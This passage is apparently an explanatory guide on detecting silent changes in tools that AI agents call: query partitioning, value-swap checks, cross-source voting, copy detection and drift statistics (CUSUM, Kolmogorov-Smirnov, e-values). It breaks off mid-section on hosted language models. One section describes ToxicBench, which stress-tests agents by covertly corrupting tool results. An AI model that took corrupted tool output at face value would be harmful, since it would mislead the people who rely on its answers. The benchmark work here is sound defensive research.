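Manuel Rigger and Zhendong Su used this three-way split to test database software in 2020. Their general method, query partitioning, splits a query into parts that should not overlap and compares the combined results with the original result. In *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*, a review of their paper, Wilson (2021) reports that they found 175 bugs in widely used systems such as MySQL and SQLite. Of these, 77 were logic bugs, in which the database returned a wrong result instead of reporting an error or crashing.

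The errors can be large. A later report in MySQL's bug tracker describes a query that counted 25 rows, although its three parts added up to 2,525. Researchers still compare new methods with the three-way split, as in *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Logic Bugs in DBMS Inner Join Optimizations* (2026).

*Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning at OOPSLA 20* (2020), the slides of Rigger's conference talk, extends the split from counts to maximums and averages. The maximum weight across all parcels must equal the largest of the parts' maximums. Averages don't simply add up, so the tester needs each part's sum and number of items. If the 60 German parcels average 3.0 kg and the other 190 average 2.5 kg, the overall average should be (180 + 475) ÷ 250 = 2.62 kg.

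Dip and colleagues use only the two-way split, so their check could raise false alarms on fields with blanks. It held for all 25 live queries they tried, a small sample.

### The value-swap check and 15 research APIs

In a simpler check, which needs no "not" filter, the harness repeats the request once with a different value in one filter, such as France instead of Germany. If the count stays at 250, the tool has probably ignored the filter. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison in SilentProbe, between a request with a filter and one without it.

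The value-swap check can raise a false alarm if the shop sent equal numbers of parcels to the two countries, but trying a third country would usually settle that. Passing the check shows only that the filter had some effect. A tool that filtered by country of origin instead of destination might still pass, because its counts for Germany and France could also differ.

Dip and colleagues tried the check in their probe of 15 public research APIs, mentioned in the first section. They sent each API a request with no filter, one with the correct filter, and two or three with a plausible wrong name for the filter. For example, they asked a gene database for `organism=human`, when the documented form puts `human[orgn]` inside the search term. Ten of the APIs ignored at least one wrong name and returned the count for no filter at all, with a success status and no warning. These are five of the ten:

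| API | Count with the wrong filter name | Correct count | Times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL (chemistry) | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | 691 |
| UniProtKB (proteins) | 55,460 | 666 | 83 |
| NCBI gene (genes) | 37,885 | 1,567 | 24 |
| GitHub search (software) | 55,661 | 17,225 | 3 |
| iNaturalist (wildlife sightings) | 18,185 | 11,212 | 1.6 |

The other five APIs rejected the wrong names with an explicit error. The value-swap check caught 26 of the 28 wrong names that the ten APIs had ignored.

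The researchers also looked for two other faults. Six of the 14 APIs they could test returned fewer records per page than requested without saying so. One of the six, a register of clinical trials, had passed the filter-name test by rejecting the wrong names, so including it raises the number of APIs that failed silently in some way to 11. Three APIs ignored a correctly named filter when its value contained a typo, such as an impossible date. In 15 further probes of those three, either the count identity or the value-swap check flagged every typo, and neither flagged the correctly spelled versions.

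A harness can catch most wrong parameter names with less work by checking them against the API's published list before it sends the request. This check doesn't help with a typo in a value or with filters written inside a search term, because the parameter name is valid in both cases. These results also don't measure how often APIs change silently, since the APIs may always have handled such mistakes this way.

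### Changes that keep a relation true

A relation can't reveal a change that affects both of its sides in the same way. Segura and colleagues planted 317 faults in four small APIs built by students, and their relations exposed 302. Of the 15 missed faults, eight altered the results of the original and follow-up requests equally, and the other seven made an API always return nothing or always return everything. If a search always returns nothing, for instance, the filtered results are still a subset of the unfiltered ones.

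The count identity can also hold when the counts are wrong. Suppose a filter for Niger matches every country whose name begins with those letters, and the shop has sent 2 parcels to Niger, 8 to Nigeria and 240 elsewhere. The tool returns 10 for "Niger" and 240 for "not Niger". These add up to the correct total of 250, although the first count should be 2.

Wrong requests can also return results that are consistent with one another. Dip and colleagues repeated the final searches behind 60 wrong answers that agents had given when using real APIs. The identity would have caught only 8 of them. In 14 cases, the agent had dropped one of the two conditions from its search. In the other 38, the agent had run a different search from the intended one, for example by searching for a plain word instead of filtering a field, and the API had returned consistent results for that search.

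To run the parcel tool's four silent changes through a relation, suppose the carrier adds a function, `get_shipment(id)`, that returns the total weight of parcels sent together. P-1042, at 2.40 kg, travelled with a parcel of 2.60 kg, so the shipment weighs 5.00 kg. Each row again starts from the original tool:

| Change | A relation that still holds | What reveals the change |
|---|---|---|
| Units | The parcels' weights add up to the shipment's: 5.29 + 5.73 = 11.02 | T-1 weighs 22.05, not 10.0 |
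| Defaults | October's parcels to Germany and elsewhere add up to October's total | Counts for each status add up to 1,240, but a count with no status gives 1,178 |
| Meaning | Net weights add up: 2.15 + 2.35 = 4.50 | T-1 weighs 8.8, not 10.0 |
| Data source | Declared weights add up: 2.50 + 3.00 = 5.50 | T-1 weighs 11.0, not 10.0 |

A relation between the tool's own results can catch only the change of defaults, because that change affects requests that leave out the status but not those that state it. The harness also has to test the right relation, since splitting October's parcels by country would not reveal the change.

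To detect the other three changes, the shop needs an anchor, a fact it knows from outside the tool. The weight of T-1 is an anchor, and a known difference can be one too. The shop could send two parcels with the same goods but 1 kg more packaging in one of them. The weights the tool returns should differ by 1.0, even if the shop has never weighed the goods. If the tool switched to pounds, the difference would be 2.2, and if it switched to net weights, the difference would be 0.

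The weights in the table add up because the carrier changed both functions at the same time. If only `get_parcel` had switched to pounds, the parcel weights would add up to 11.02 and the shipment weight would still be 5.00. Testing a relation between functions that different teams maintain, or that draw on different databases, is therefore more likely to reveal a change than testing one within a single function.

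Lookups like `get_parcel` have fewer relations to test than counts and searches. Dip and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 84 operations in 13 public APIs. All 43 searches and lists allowed at least one exact check, such as the count identity, a value swap or a test that every returned record matches the filter. Only 5 of the 16 lookups by ID allowed one.

### Estimated totals, changing data and extra calls

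Some services only estimate the total number of results. One YouTube search reported 3,899 results but returned 16. In 26.8% of Segura and colleagues' test searches, the reported total differed from the number of videos returned. YouTube's English documentation describes the total as approximate. The researchers ignored it and counted the returned videos instead, which took longer. They also kept to searches with few results, usually no more than 50, because a service might omit items from a long list to save time.

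Live data can change between two requests even when the tool works. Li and colleagues saw one count fall from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042 between two calls. The count identity requires the counts to match, so a parcel delivered between the calls can cause a false alarm. The value-swap check instead treats matching results as the sign of a fault, so a small change in the data can hide a fault. In Dip and colleagues' tests with badly formatted dates on iNaturalist, four wrong answers passed the check for this reason.

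Segura and colleagues repeated each failed test and recorded only the failures that recurred. The harness can also allow some tolerance. Even a 5% tolerance would catch a tool that ignores a filter completely, because the two parts would add up to twice the total, but it would miss a count that was too high by one. For the parcel tool, asking about a finished month avoids most of the problem.

The full count identity needs two extra requests for every filter, so a count with three filters takes seven requests instead of one. In Dip and colleagues' tests, the average was 5.2 extra requests per result. If the harness stops at the first failure, that average falls to 2.3 for a faulty result but stays at 5.2 for a correct one. Many services limit how many requests a customer can send, and some charge for each.

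A silent change persists from call to call, so the harness doesn't have to test every call. If it tests a random one in 20, the average number of extra requests for three filters falls from six per call to 0.3. The chance of testing none of 60 calls is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Until the first test, the agent would use every wrong count it received.

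## Comparing a tool with independent sources

The known weight of test parcel T-1 can only be used to check the tool's answer for that parcel. A shop that weighs every parcel on its own scales before the carrier collects it can check every weight `get_parcel` returns. Suppose the scales show 2.40 kg for P-1042 and the tool returns 5.29. Either one value is wrong or the two measure different things, but the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which to believe. If a delivery depot also weighed the parcel and got 2.41 kg, the tool's value is the one that disagrees with the other two.

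### Five satellites to detect a fault, six to exclude it

The same reasoning applies to satellite navigation receivers. A receiver measures its distance from each satellite and has to work out four unknowns: three coordinates and the error in its own clock. Four measurements always fit some position exactly, even if one is wrong. With five, a large error shows up because no position fits them all. But any four of the five will still fit perfectly, so the receiver can't identify the faulty satellite. With six, it can leave out each satellite in turn, and only the set without the faulty one still fits.

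The FAA's *Section 1. Navigation Aids*, part of the US aviation regulator's manual for pilots, gives these numbers as requirements. An altimeter that measures air pressure can replace one satellite in either case. The receiver gives one warning when it has too few satellites to run the check and a different one when it finds an inconsistency. A harness should likewise record "couldn't compare" separately from "agreed".

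Even with enough sources, large ordinary errors can make it hard to detect a fault or tell which source is faulty. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) includes calculations from a time when the US military deliberately degraded the signal. With 21 working satellites, a receiver on approach to an airport could detect a fault 71% of the time and identify the faulty satellite 38% of the time. Without the degradation, the figures for an ordinary receiver rose to 95% and 68%. With the signal still degraded, adding an altimeter raised identification from 38% to 81%.

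### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose each of three sources is wrong 5% of the time, and an error in one makes an error in another no more likely. A majority vote can go wrong only if at least two sources are wrong together:

```
P(at least two wrong)  =  3 × 0.05² × 0.95  +  0.05³  ≈  0.7%
```

This is an upper limit, because two wrong sources may give different answers. There is then no majority, and the disagreement raises an alarm.

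A common-cause failure is one fault that makes supposedly independent sources wrong together, as when Ariane 5's backup unit failed in the same way as the main one. If a fifth of each source's errors have a common cause, all three are wrong together 1% of the time, and each is wrong by itself about 4% of the time:

```
P(at least two wrong)  ≈  0.01  +  0.99 × (3 × 0.04² × 0.96 + 0.04³)  ≈  1.5%
```

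Adding more sources helps much less when they share errors:

| Number of sources | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, a fifth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.1% |

The last column cannot fall below 1%, however many sources are added. Satellite receivers have this weakness too. The FAA says that the receivers' consistency check is only partly effective against spoofing, in which false signals imitate real ones, and that air traffic controllers may be the only people who can spot the error.

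The formulas also assume occasional errors, whereas a silent change makes a tool wrong on every request. The majority is then correct only when both other sources are right, which happens for 0.95² ≈ 90% of parcels. The shop should therefore look for a source that is repeatedly outvoted and replace it.

### Independently written programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several people write separate programs from one specification, and a vote among the programs decides the output. Its supporters expected the programs to fail independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

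Students at two American universities, 3,000 miles apart, wrote 27 programs that each had to decide whether radar reflections came from a threatening missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

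Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Some of the shared faults were easy to understand. A program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

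The result annoyed Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several former students. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, quote their objections at length, though naturally in order to rebut them:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| The programming was casual and the testing inadequate | The programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where those had reported failure rates |
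| A UCLA experiment found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance | Different faults can still make programs fail on the same input, and UCLA had not tested for that |
| The problem was too small to allow much diversity | UCLA's longer specification prescribed algorithms, which left less room for diversity |
| A vote should compare each of a program's 241 results separately | Voting that way gave identical results |

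The third objection has some force, since both experiments used small programs. Knight and Leveson have the better argument on independence itself. They also cite a later NASA experiment with 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in which a group including one of the critics reached the same conclusion. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

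Voting still reduced failures by a factor of about 18. According to the figures in the reply, the average program failed on 0.07% of cases and a vote among three failed on 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been several hundredfold. Knight and Leveson claimed only that calculations based on independence may overestimate the benefit of voting, not that the method was useless.

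Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with multiple versions of a program again, because language models have made code easy to write. An agent could now write three separate wrappers for the parcel tool, but after the switch to pounds all three would receive the same 5.29.

### Two services, one set of exchange rates

Data sources can also look independent when they aren't. An agent that needs the euro's exchange rate might compare two online services. Eulerpool's *API Documentation* describes a request that returns the reference rates of the European Central Bank (ECB). In late 2024, Frankfurter, a free currency service, said it tracked rates from institutions such as the ECB. If both services take a rate from the ECB, comparing them can reveal that one copied it wrongly or is out of date, but can't reveal an error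 by the ECB.

Adding more services may not help. DIAdata's *ECB Foreign Exchange Data* describes retrieving the same rates without processing them, and Bundesbank's *Exchange rate statistics* (2026) reprints them. A vote among all four could count the ECB's rates four times.

Some values would match an independent source even if the tool had stopped updating. For example, the Bundesbank's tables give 1.9558 Bulgarian lev to the euro for every month listed from March to September 2025, and Frankfurter's sample response from November 2024 has the same figure.

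A source can also change where it gets its data. Frankfurter now draws on 111 central banks and other official sources. API Evangelist's *Frankfurter* says the current version blends rates from different institutions, while an older version remains frozen. Somebody who had recorded "Frankfurter: ECB" would need to check again, because the blending might now explain a difference from the ECB's rate.

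### Detecting copies from shared errors

Sources often don't disclose where they get their data. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), found a way to detect copying from the data alone. They begin with five sources that list where five computer scientists work:

| Researcher | True employer | Sources that give it | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | 1, 3 and 4 | Berkeley (source 2), Microsoft (source 5) |
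| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | 1 and 2 | University of Wisconsin (sources 3, 4 and 5) |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | All five | None |
| Carey | University of California, Irvine | 1 | AT&T (source 2), BEA (sources 3, 4 and 5) |
| Halevy | Google | 1 and 2 | University of Washington (sources 3, 4 and 5) |

Source 1 lists the correct employer for everyone. Sources 4 and 5 copied source 3, with a few errors, so a simple vote gives the wrong employer for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy.

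Two honest sources will often agree on the truth, since there is only one truth to find. But there are many ways to be wrong, so two independent sources rarely make the same mistake. Dong and colleagues turn this into odds. Let e be the chance that an independently supplied value is wrong, n the number of equally likely wrong values, and c the share of values that a copier copies. Each item then multiplies the odds of copying by one of these factors:

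```
both give the same true value     c / (1 − e)  +  (1 − c)   =    1.2
both give the same false value    c × n / e    +  (1 − c)   ≈  400
they give different values        1 − c                     =    0.2
```

The numbers on the right use e = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8, the settings for a test on real bookshops. Suppose two shops agree on who wrote nine out of ten books, and the chance of copying was 20% before the comparison. The probability of copying rises to 21% if all nine shared answers are true, and to 99% if one of them is false.

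The method must discount copies to find the truth, but it needs to know the truth to spot the shared errors that reveal copying. It therefore starts with a guess and alternates between the two steps until the answers stop changing. In the example, it finds all five employers by the fourth round.

The bookshop data came from 877 sellers on the website AbeBooks. The researchers checked the author lists for 100 books against the books' covers. Simple voting got 71% of the lists right, and the researchers' best method got 89%. Among 2,916 pairs of shops with at least ten books in common, that method identified 508 that were probably dependent. Popularity was a poor guide to accuracy, since a vote among only the ten shops that others seemed to copy most was right 58% of the time.

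The formula's weak point for numbers from tools is its assumption that all wrong values are equally likely. Two services that independently switched to pounds would both return 5.29 for P-1042, and the formula would treat this as strong evidence of copying. Dong and colleagues offer an extension for common errors, but it requires an estimate of how common each error is. A shared unusual mistake, such as the same two swapped digits, is better evidence of copying than a common one.

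### When an agent's second check is corrupted too

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) tests whether agents recover from a wrong result when they can check it. Its benchmark, ToxicBench, gives an agent small tables and a question, such as which shop had the highest revenue. A program between the agent and its tools changes a result, for example by attaching the right amount to the wrong shop, but leaves the original table correct. Each task also runs without the change.

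With a GPT model on 118 tasks, success fell by between 26 and 39 percentage points, depending on the software that ran the agent:

| Agent software | Correct with true results | Correct with a corrupted result | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 32 |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 39 |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 26 |

In 14–26% of the runs meant to contain an error, the program never changed a result, so these figures understate the damage from errors that reached the agent. On a smaller set of numerical tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's average success fell from 99% to 49% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 99% to 78%.

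Tao and Yin then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a second attempt at the same 118 tasks. The corruption happened only once, so later calls could return correct data.

| Method | Correct despite a corrupted result |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| Start again without seeing the first answer | 100% |
| Check the first answer against the data | 90% |
| Check the first answer, with a checklist for both attempts | 97% |

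An ordinary retry did at least as well as an explicit check. However, the low score for checking without a checklist may be partly due to scoring errors. On a separate set of 20 tasks, human readers judged all of that method's answers correct, while the automatic scorer accepted 80%. Second attempts roughly doubled the time, from 17 seconds to between 34 and 40 seconds.

The advantage of retrying depends on the second result being correct. In another experiment, the program could corrupt every relevant result, with a probability between 25% and 100%. In 101 of the 1,054 runs where an error reached the agent, the agent checked properly and still gave the wrong answer. In 78 of those, every check had returned corrupted data. The other 23 included at least one unaltered result, but Tao and Yin could automatically match only one of these to the correct answer, so the agents weren't necessarily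 ignoring good evidence.

A more controlled test used 24 questions about public tables of penguins, cars and bicycle hire. Claude Haiku 4.5 first received a wrong result and gave a wrong answer to every question. It then either started again or reviewed its work, twice per question, and received a new result:

| Second result | Correct after starting again | Correct after reviewing |
|---|---|---|
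| True | 48 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| Corrupted | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The original rows remained correct, so the agent could have checked a wrong average by asking for the sum and the count. It never did so when the results were corrupted. The agent had to make the first call and was asked for a single number, so this setup doesn't show how often an agent would investigate unprompted. However, the quality of the new evidence mattered more than the instruction to review.

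Tao and Yin distinguish three kinds of independence. For the parcel tool, calling `get_parcel` again gives a new observation, adding up weights from `get_shipment` gives a new route to the same data, and weighing the parcel on the shop's scales gives a new source. A silent change that affects the original answer can also affect the first two. None of the 133 original tasks in ToxicBench offered a separate source, so the benchmark can't measure how well agents would use one.

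### Setting up the comparison

Ordinary code in the harness can make the comparison, so the shop needn't rely on the agent to think of it. The preparation has four steps:

1. **Trace each source to its origin.** The shop asks who measured the value and with what. A tracking website that displays the carrier's weights is a copy, and the shop's own scales are a separate source. The answer needs a date, because origins change.
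2. **Align units, definitions and times.** A product catalogue that lists only the contents of a parcel would differ from the gross weight by the packaging. For exchange rates, Frankfurter's 2024 documentation gives about 16:00 Central European Time for the daily update, so a request at 15:30 and another at 16:30 could return rates for different days.
3. **Set a tolerance from past disagreement.** Suppose the two sets of scales differed by more than 0.05 kg for only 10 of the last 1,000 parcels. A tolerance of 0.05 kg then has a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The shop also has to confirm that the tool was right during that period, for instance with known-answer calls, or the tolerance will include the fault.
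4. **Decide in advance who wins.** The shop might use the carrier's weight when the two agree within the tolerance, and hold the surcharge when they don't. The FAA gives private pilots a rule of this kind: if a satellite receiver without fault detection disagrees with another method of navigation, they should be suspicious of the satellite position.

Sources differ in quality even after this preparation. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015), Li, Dong and colleagues compared websites that published share prices and flight times. They expected fairly clean data but found conflicting values for about 70% of the items. The causes included different definitions, old data and wrong units. A shop that skipped the second step might spend most of its time investigating differences that weren't faults.

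### What a second source reveals about the parcel tool

The shop can compare weights with its packing scales and monthly counts with its own dispatch log:

| Change | Parcel tool | Shop's own record | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5.29 | 2.40 | 2.89 |
| Defaults | 1,178 | 1,240 | 62 |
| Meaning | 2.15 | 2.40 | 0.25 |
| Data source | 2.50 | 2.40 | 0.10 |

The comparison reveals all four changes, including the three that didn't show up when the tool's results were checked against each other. It also works for parcels the shop has never looked up before. The tracking website would reveal none of the changes if it got its figures by sending the same requests to the same tool.

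The change of data source is the easiest to miss. As with T-1, it shows up only because the shop rounded the weight up on the form. If the shop declared exactly what its scales showed, the tool would return that same reading, and the two sources would really be one. They would also agree more closely than before, since separate scales usually differ by a few grams. If sources that used to differ slightly match exactly over a long run, that is a reason to trace their origins again.

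## Watching a tool's outputs over time for drift

A shop without a second source can compare the tool's recent results with its past ones to look for drift, which is a change over time in the statistical distribution of the outputs. One weight of 5.29 looks ordinary, but if the typical parcel weight rises from 2.0 to 4.4 overnight, something has probably changed. The shop takes the past results from a reference period in which known-answer calls confirmed that the tool was right.

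Engineers who run machine-learning systems have watched for drift for years. In 2019, Eric Breck and colleagues described how Google checks each new batch of data against a schema and against earlier batches. In *Failing Loudly*, published the same year, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues compared statistical methods for detecting shifts in data.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic compares two whole distributions. Let F_ref(x) be the share of reference weights that are at or below x, and F_new(x) the same share among recent weights. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

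```
D  =  maximum over x of  | F_ref(x) − F_new(x) |
```

Suppose the median weight in the reference period was 2 kg, and the natural logarithms of the weights had a standard deviation of 0.8 (the first section assumed 1). About 69% of the reference weights are below 2.97. After a switch to pounds, 31% are below 2.97, so D is about 0.38. With a large reference sample, D exceeds about 1.36/√n by chance in 5% of samples of n recent weights. This limit is 0.38 for 13 weights, so the test needs one or two dozen recent weights to detect the switch.

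The statistic can also detect a change that doesn't affect the average. If the tool started rounding weights to whole kilograms, the average would stay at about 2.75 kg, but D would be about 0.17. D is less sensitive to changes among the lightest or heaviest parcels, where both shares are close to 0 or 1.

According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), commercial software for monitoring language models generally uses this test for continuous measures. For categories, such as a parcel's status, it uses the Population Stability Index, which compares the share of results in each category.

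### The CUSUM chart

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs a batch of recent results, and the shop has to decide how large to make it. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, updates after every result. In the form given in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the chart for upward shifts is

```
z      =  (log weight − reference mean) / reference standard deviation
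C_new  =  max(0, C_old + z − k)          alarm when C_new > h
```

While nothing has changed, z averages 0 and the allowance k keeps returning C to 0. If the average of z rises above k, C starts to climb. A second chart detects falls in the average in the same way.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift that the user wants to catch, and gives 0.5 as a common default. This suits a switch to pounds, which adds ln 2.205 = 0.79 to every log weight, or 0.99 standard deviations. The table follows nine parcels with k = 0.5 and h = 5:

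| True weight (kg) | C if the tool returns kilograms | Weight in pounds | C if the tool returns pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | 0 | 5.29 | 0.72 |
| 1.10 | 0 | 2.43 | 0.46 |
| 3.50 | 0.20 | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 1.76 | 0.99 |
| 6.20 | 0.91 | 13.67 | 2.89 |
| 2.00 | 0.41 | 4.41 | 3.38 |
| 4.10 | 0.81 | 9.04 | 4.76 |
| 1.60 | 0.03 | 3.53 | 4.97 |
| 2.60 | 0 | 5.73 | 5.79 (alarm) |

If log weights follow a bell curve, a standard approximation gives an average delay of about ten results and one false alarm per 930 or so correct results, which could mean one a day for a busy shop. Raising h to 10 increases the delay to about 21 results but makes false alarms about 150 times rarer.

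A Shewhart chart is simpler and judges each result separately. If it raised an alarm whenever a log weight was more than three standard deviations above the mean, it would take about 45 results to catch the switch. *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) describes CUSUM as mainly a method for gradual shifts, though it can also outperform a Shewhart chart on sudden ones. CUSUM is therefore better for quickly catching a lasting shift in the average, and Kolmogorov-Smirnov for catching a change in the shape of the distribution.

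### Small changes need many results

The other changes to the parcel tool move the average much less. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift with a test at the 5% level, against a known mean, the shop needs

```
n  =  ( (1.96 + 0.84) / shift in standard deviations )²
```

| Change | Shift in standard deviations | Results needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kilograms to pounds | 0.99 | 8 |
| Gross to net, if packaging is 10% of the weight | 0.13 | 450 |
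| Gross to net, if packaging is 5% of the weight | 0.064 | 1,900 |
| Scales to declared weights, if sellers overstate by 4% | 0.05 | 3,000 |

Halving the shift quadruples the number of results needed to detect it. The CUSUM chart above would be little use for detecting a 5% fall, because its downward version would take about 550 results to raise an alarm, compared with 930 if nothing had changed. The change of defaults is even harder to detect, because it lowers October's count by 5% and a shop's sales can easily vary by more than that from month to month.

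Measuring something less variable helps more than waiting for more results. Parcels that contain the same product should weigh almost the same, so the shop could divide each weight by that product's average in the reference period. If the ratio varies by only about 5%, a 5% fall is a shift of one standard deviation, which a CUSUM chart detects in about ten results instead of hundreds.

The change of data source might show up in the last digit of the weights. On scales that read to 0.01 kg, about one weight in ten ends in a zero. Sellers who declare 2.50 or 3.00 produce a zero every time, while a scale would produce five zeros in a row by chance only once in 100,000. Sandford and Rayner used the same kind of clue when they checked for whole numbers in the ship records.

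### Tests that stay valid after every call

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if it runs once, on a number of results fixed in advance. A harness that tests again after every call has many more chances to raise a false alarm. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that ordinary p-values lose their guarantee when someone can stop and act at any time.

Repeating a significance test after every new output raises the chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect for a language model that scores other models' answers. After every new score, Li ran a test at the 5% significance level on a moving window of recent scores. This raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. In runs with a real change, 16 of the 60 detections came before the change, so they were also false alarms.

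An e-value avoids this problem. It is a number, never negative, that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. One way to think of it is as the payout from a fair bet of one dollar that the tool has changed. For a suspected switch to pounds, the shop can use the likelihood ratio from the first section:

```
e  =  (probability of the reading if in pounds) / (probability if in kilograms)
   =  exp(s × z − s²/2),   where s = 0.99

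E  =  e₁ × e₂ × ... × eₙ
```

E is what the shop would have if it bet all its winnings again on each new result. If the tool still returns kilograms, the shop can't expect to get richer. The chance that E ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, no matter how often anyone checks it (Ville's inequality). So if the shop raises an alarm when E reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false one is at most 1%. For the nine parcels in the table, E reaches 29 after six weights and 115 after seven if the tool returns pounds, and falls to 0.05 after all nine if it returns kilograms.

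The drawback of this guarantee is that each correct result tends to shrink E. After 1,000 correct results, the tool would have to return roughly 1,000 weights in pounds just to bring E back to 1. *E-detectors* (2022) describes methods for detecting a change that could begin at any time. In this example, one of them amounts to resetting E to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The guarantee is then weaker, because false alarms will eventually happen, but on average the first takes at least 1/α results.

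This version is equivalent to the CUSUM chart. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and h = 5 corresponds to an alarm when the product reaches about 140. The theory guarantees an average of at least 140 results before a false alarm, and the approximation for a bell curve gives an average of 930.

The likelihood ratio works only if the shop knows the usual distribution of weights. Li uses other e-values, which require only that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that their usual average is known. These e-values detected the change in all 60 runs when the scoring model was replaced with a new version. When scoring became slightly more lenient, Page-Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM that Li had calibrated to limit false alarms, detected the shift only 8% of the time.

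Small changes take many results to detect, whichever test is used. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) gives the best possible average delay as roughly ln(1/α) divided by a measure of how different the two distributions are. This limit applies even to someone who knows both distributions exactly. For the parcel tool, the measure is s²/2, so with α = 0.01 the delay is about 9 results for a switch to pounds and 2,200 for a 5% fall.

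### False alarms from testing many things at once

If the shop tests 200 numeric fields from its tools for drift each day at the 1% level, it should expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day, and only 13% of days will have none.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Testing each field at 0.01/200 = 0.005% keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to at most 1%, but each field then needs about twice as many results for the same power. With e-values, the shop raises the alarm threshold from 100 to 20,000, which increases the best possible delay in detecting the switch to pounds from about 9 results to 20. The shop could also test fewer fields, since the agent probably uses only a few of the 200.

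Combining data reduces the number of tests but can hide a local fault. If one of the carrier's 20 equally busy depots switched to pounds, the overall average would move only a twentieth as much as if all of them had switched, and the shop would need about 3,200 results to notice. Testing each depot separately, with the Bonferroni correction, would need about 15 results from the faulty depot, or 300 in all. Li found that when a language model's quality fell in only one topic, a test on the combined scores never detected the fall, but separate tests for each topic did.

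A very large sample can make a test too sensitive. With a million weights a day, a test can detect a shift of 0.2%, which makes no practical difference to the surcharge. The shop should therefore also set a minimum shift worth investigating.

### False alarms from a changed mix of requests

The distribution of results also depends on what the shop asks about. Suppose small goods typically weigh 1.5 kg and garden furniture 6 kg. If furniture rises from 20% to 40% of parcels in spring, the average log weight goes up by

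```
(0.40 − 0.20) × (ln 6 − ln 1.5)  =  0.28
```

This is more than five times the effect of a 5% change from gross to net, although the tool hasn't changed. In the same way, a change in the mix of ships produced a false fall in recorded sea temperatures in 1945. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) notes a similar problem in lending, where a change in the mix of borrowers can alter measures of how well a risk model works.

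One remedy is to compare similar things, such as furniture with furniture, Mondays with Mondays, and December with last December. Dividing each weight by the product's usual weight does this too. But these comparisons don't work for a product the shop has never sold, because it has no reference.

The other remedy is to send the same requests every time. If the shop looks up the same 100 delivered parcels every day, a new product range can't affect the results. Li monitored the scoring model this way, by having it repeatedly score a fixed set of answers that people had already scored. Changes in the product being evaluated couldn't affect those scores, so any drift had to come from the scoring model.

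For delivered parcels, comparing the new value with the last one is enough. You need statistics when a tool can give different answers to the same request without having changed, as language models do.

### Hosted language models as changing tools

A hosted language model runs on a provider's computers and returns its output through an API. Agents call such models to summarize documents or classify messages, and usually run on one themselves. The provider can change the model, its software or its hardware without changing the model's name.

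*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), an early study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, made this problem widely known. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version that it wasn't, so the drop reflected a change in GPT-4's default answer, not a loss of skill. The study also counted the June version's code as failing when the model had only added formatting marks around it.

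The criticism was right about the model's ability, but a program that ran the model's code directly would still have broken. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions that were openly different, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. *The Dice Roll Method* mistakenly cites the study as evidence that a model changed while its version name stayed the same.

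### Comparing whole answers

Later researchers asked whether the distribution of answers had changed, instead of whether the answers had become worse. *You've Changed* (2025) applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to generated text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a distance based on how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word) or character in the same position:

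```
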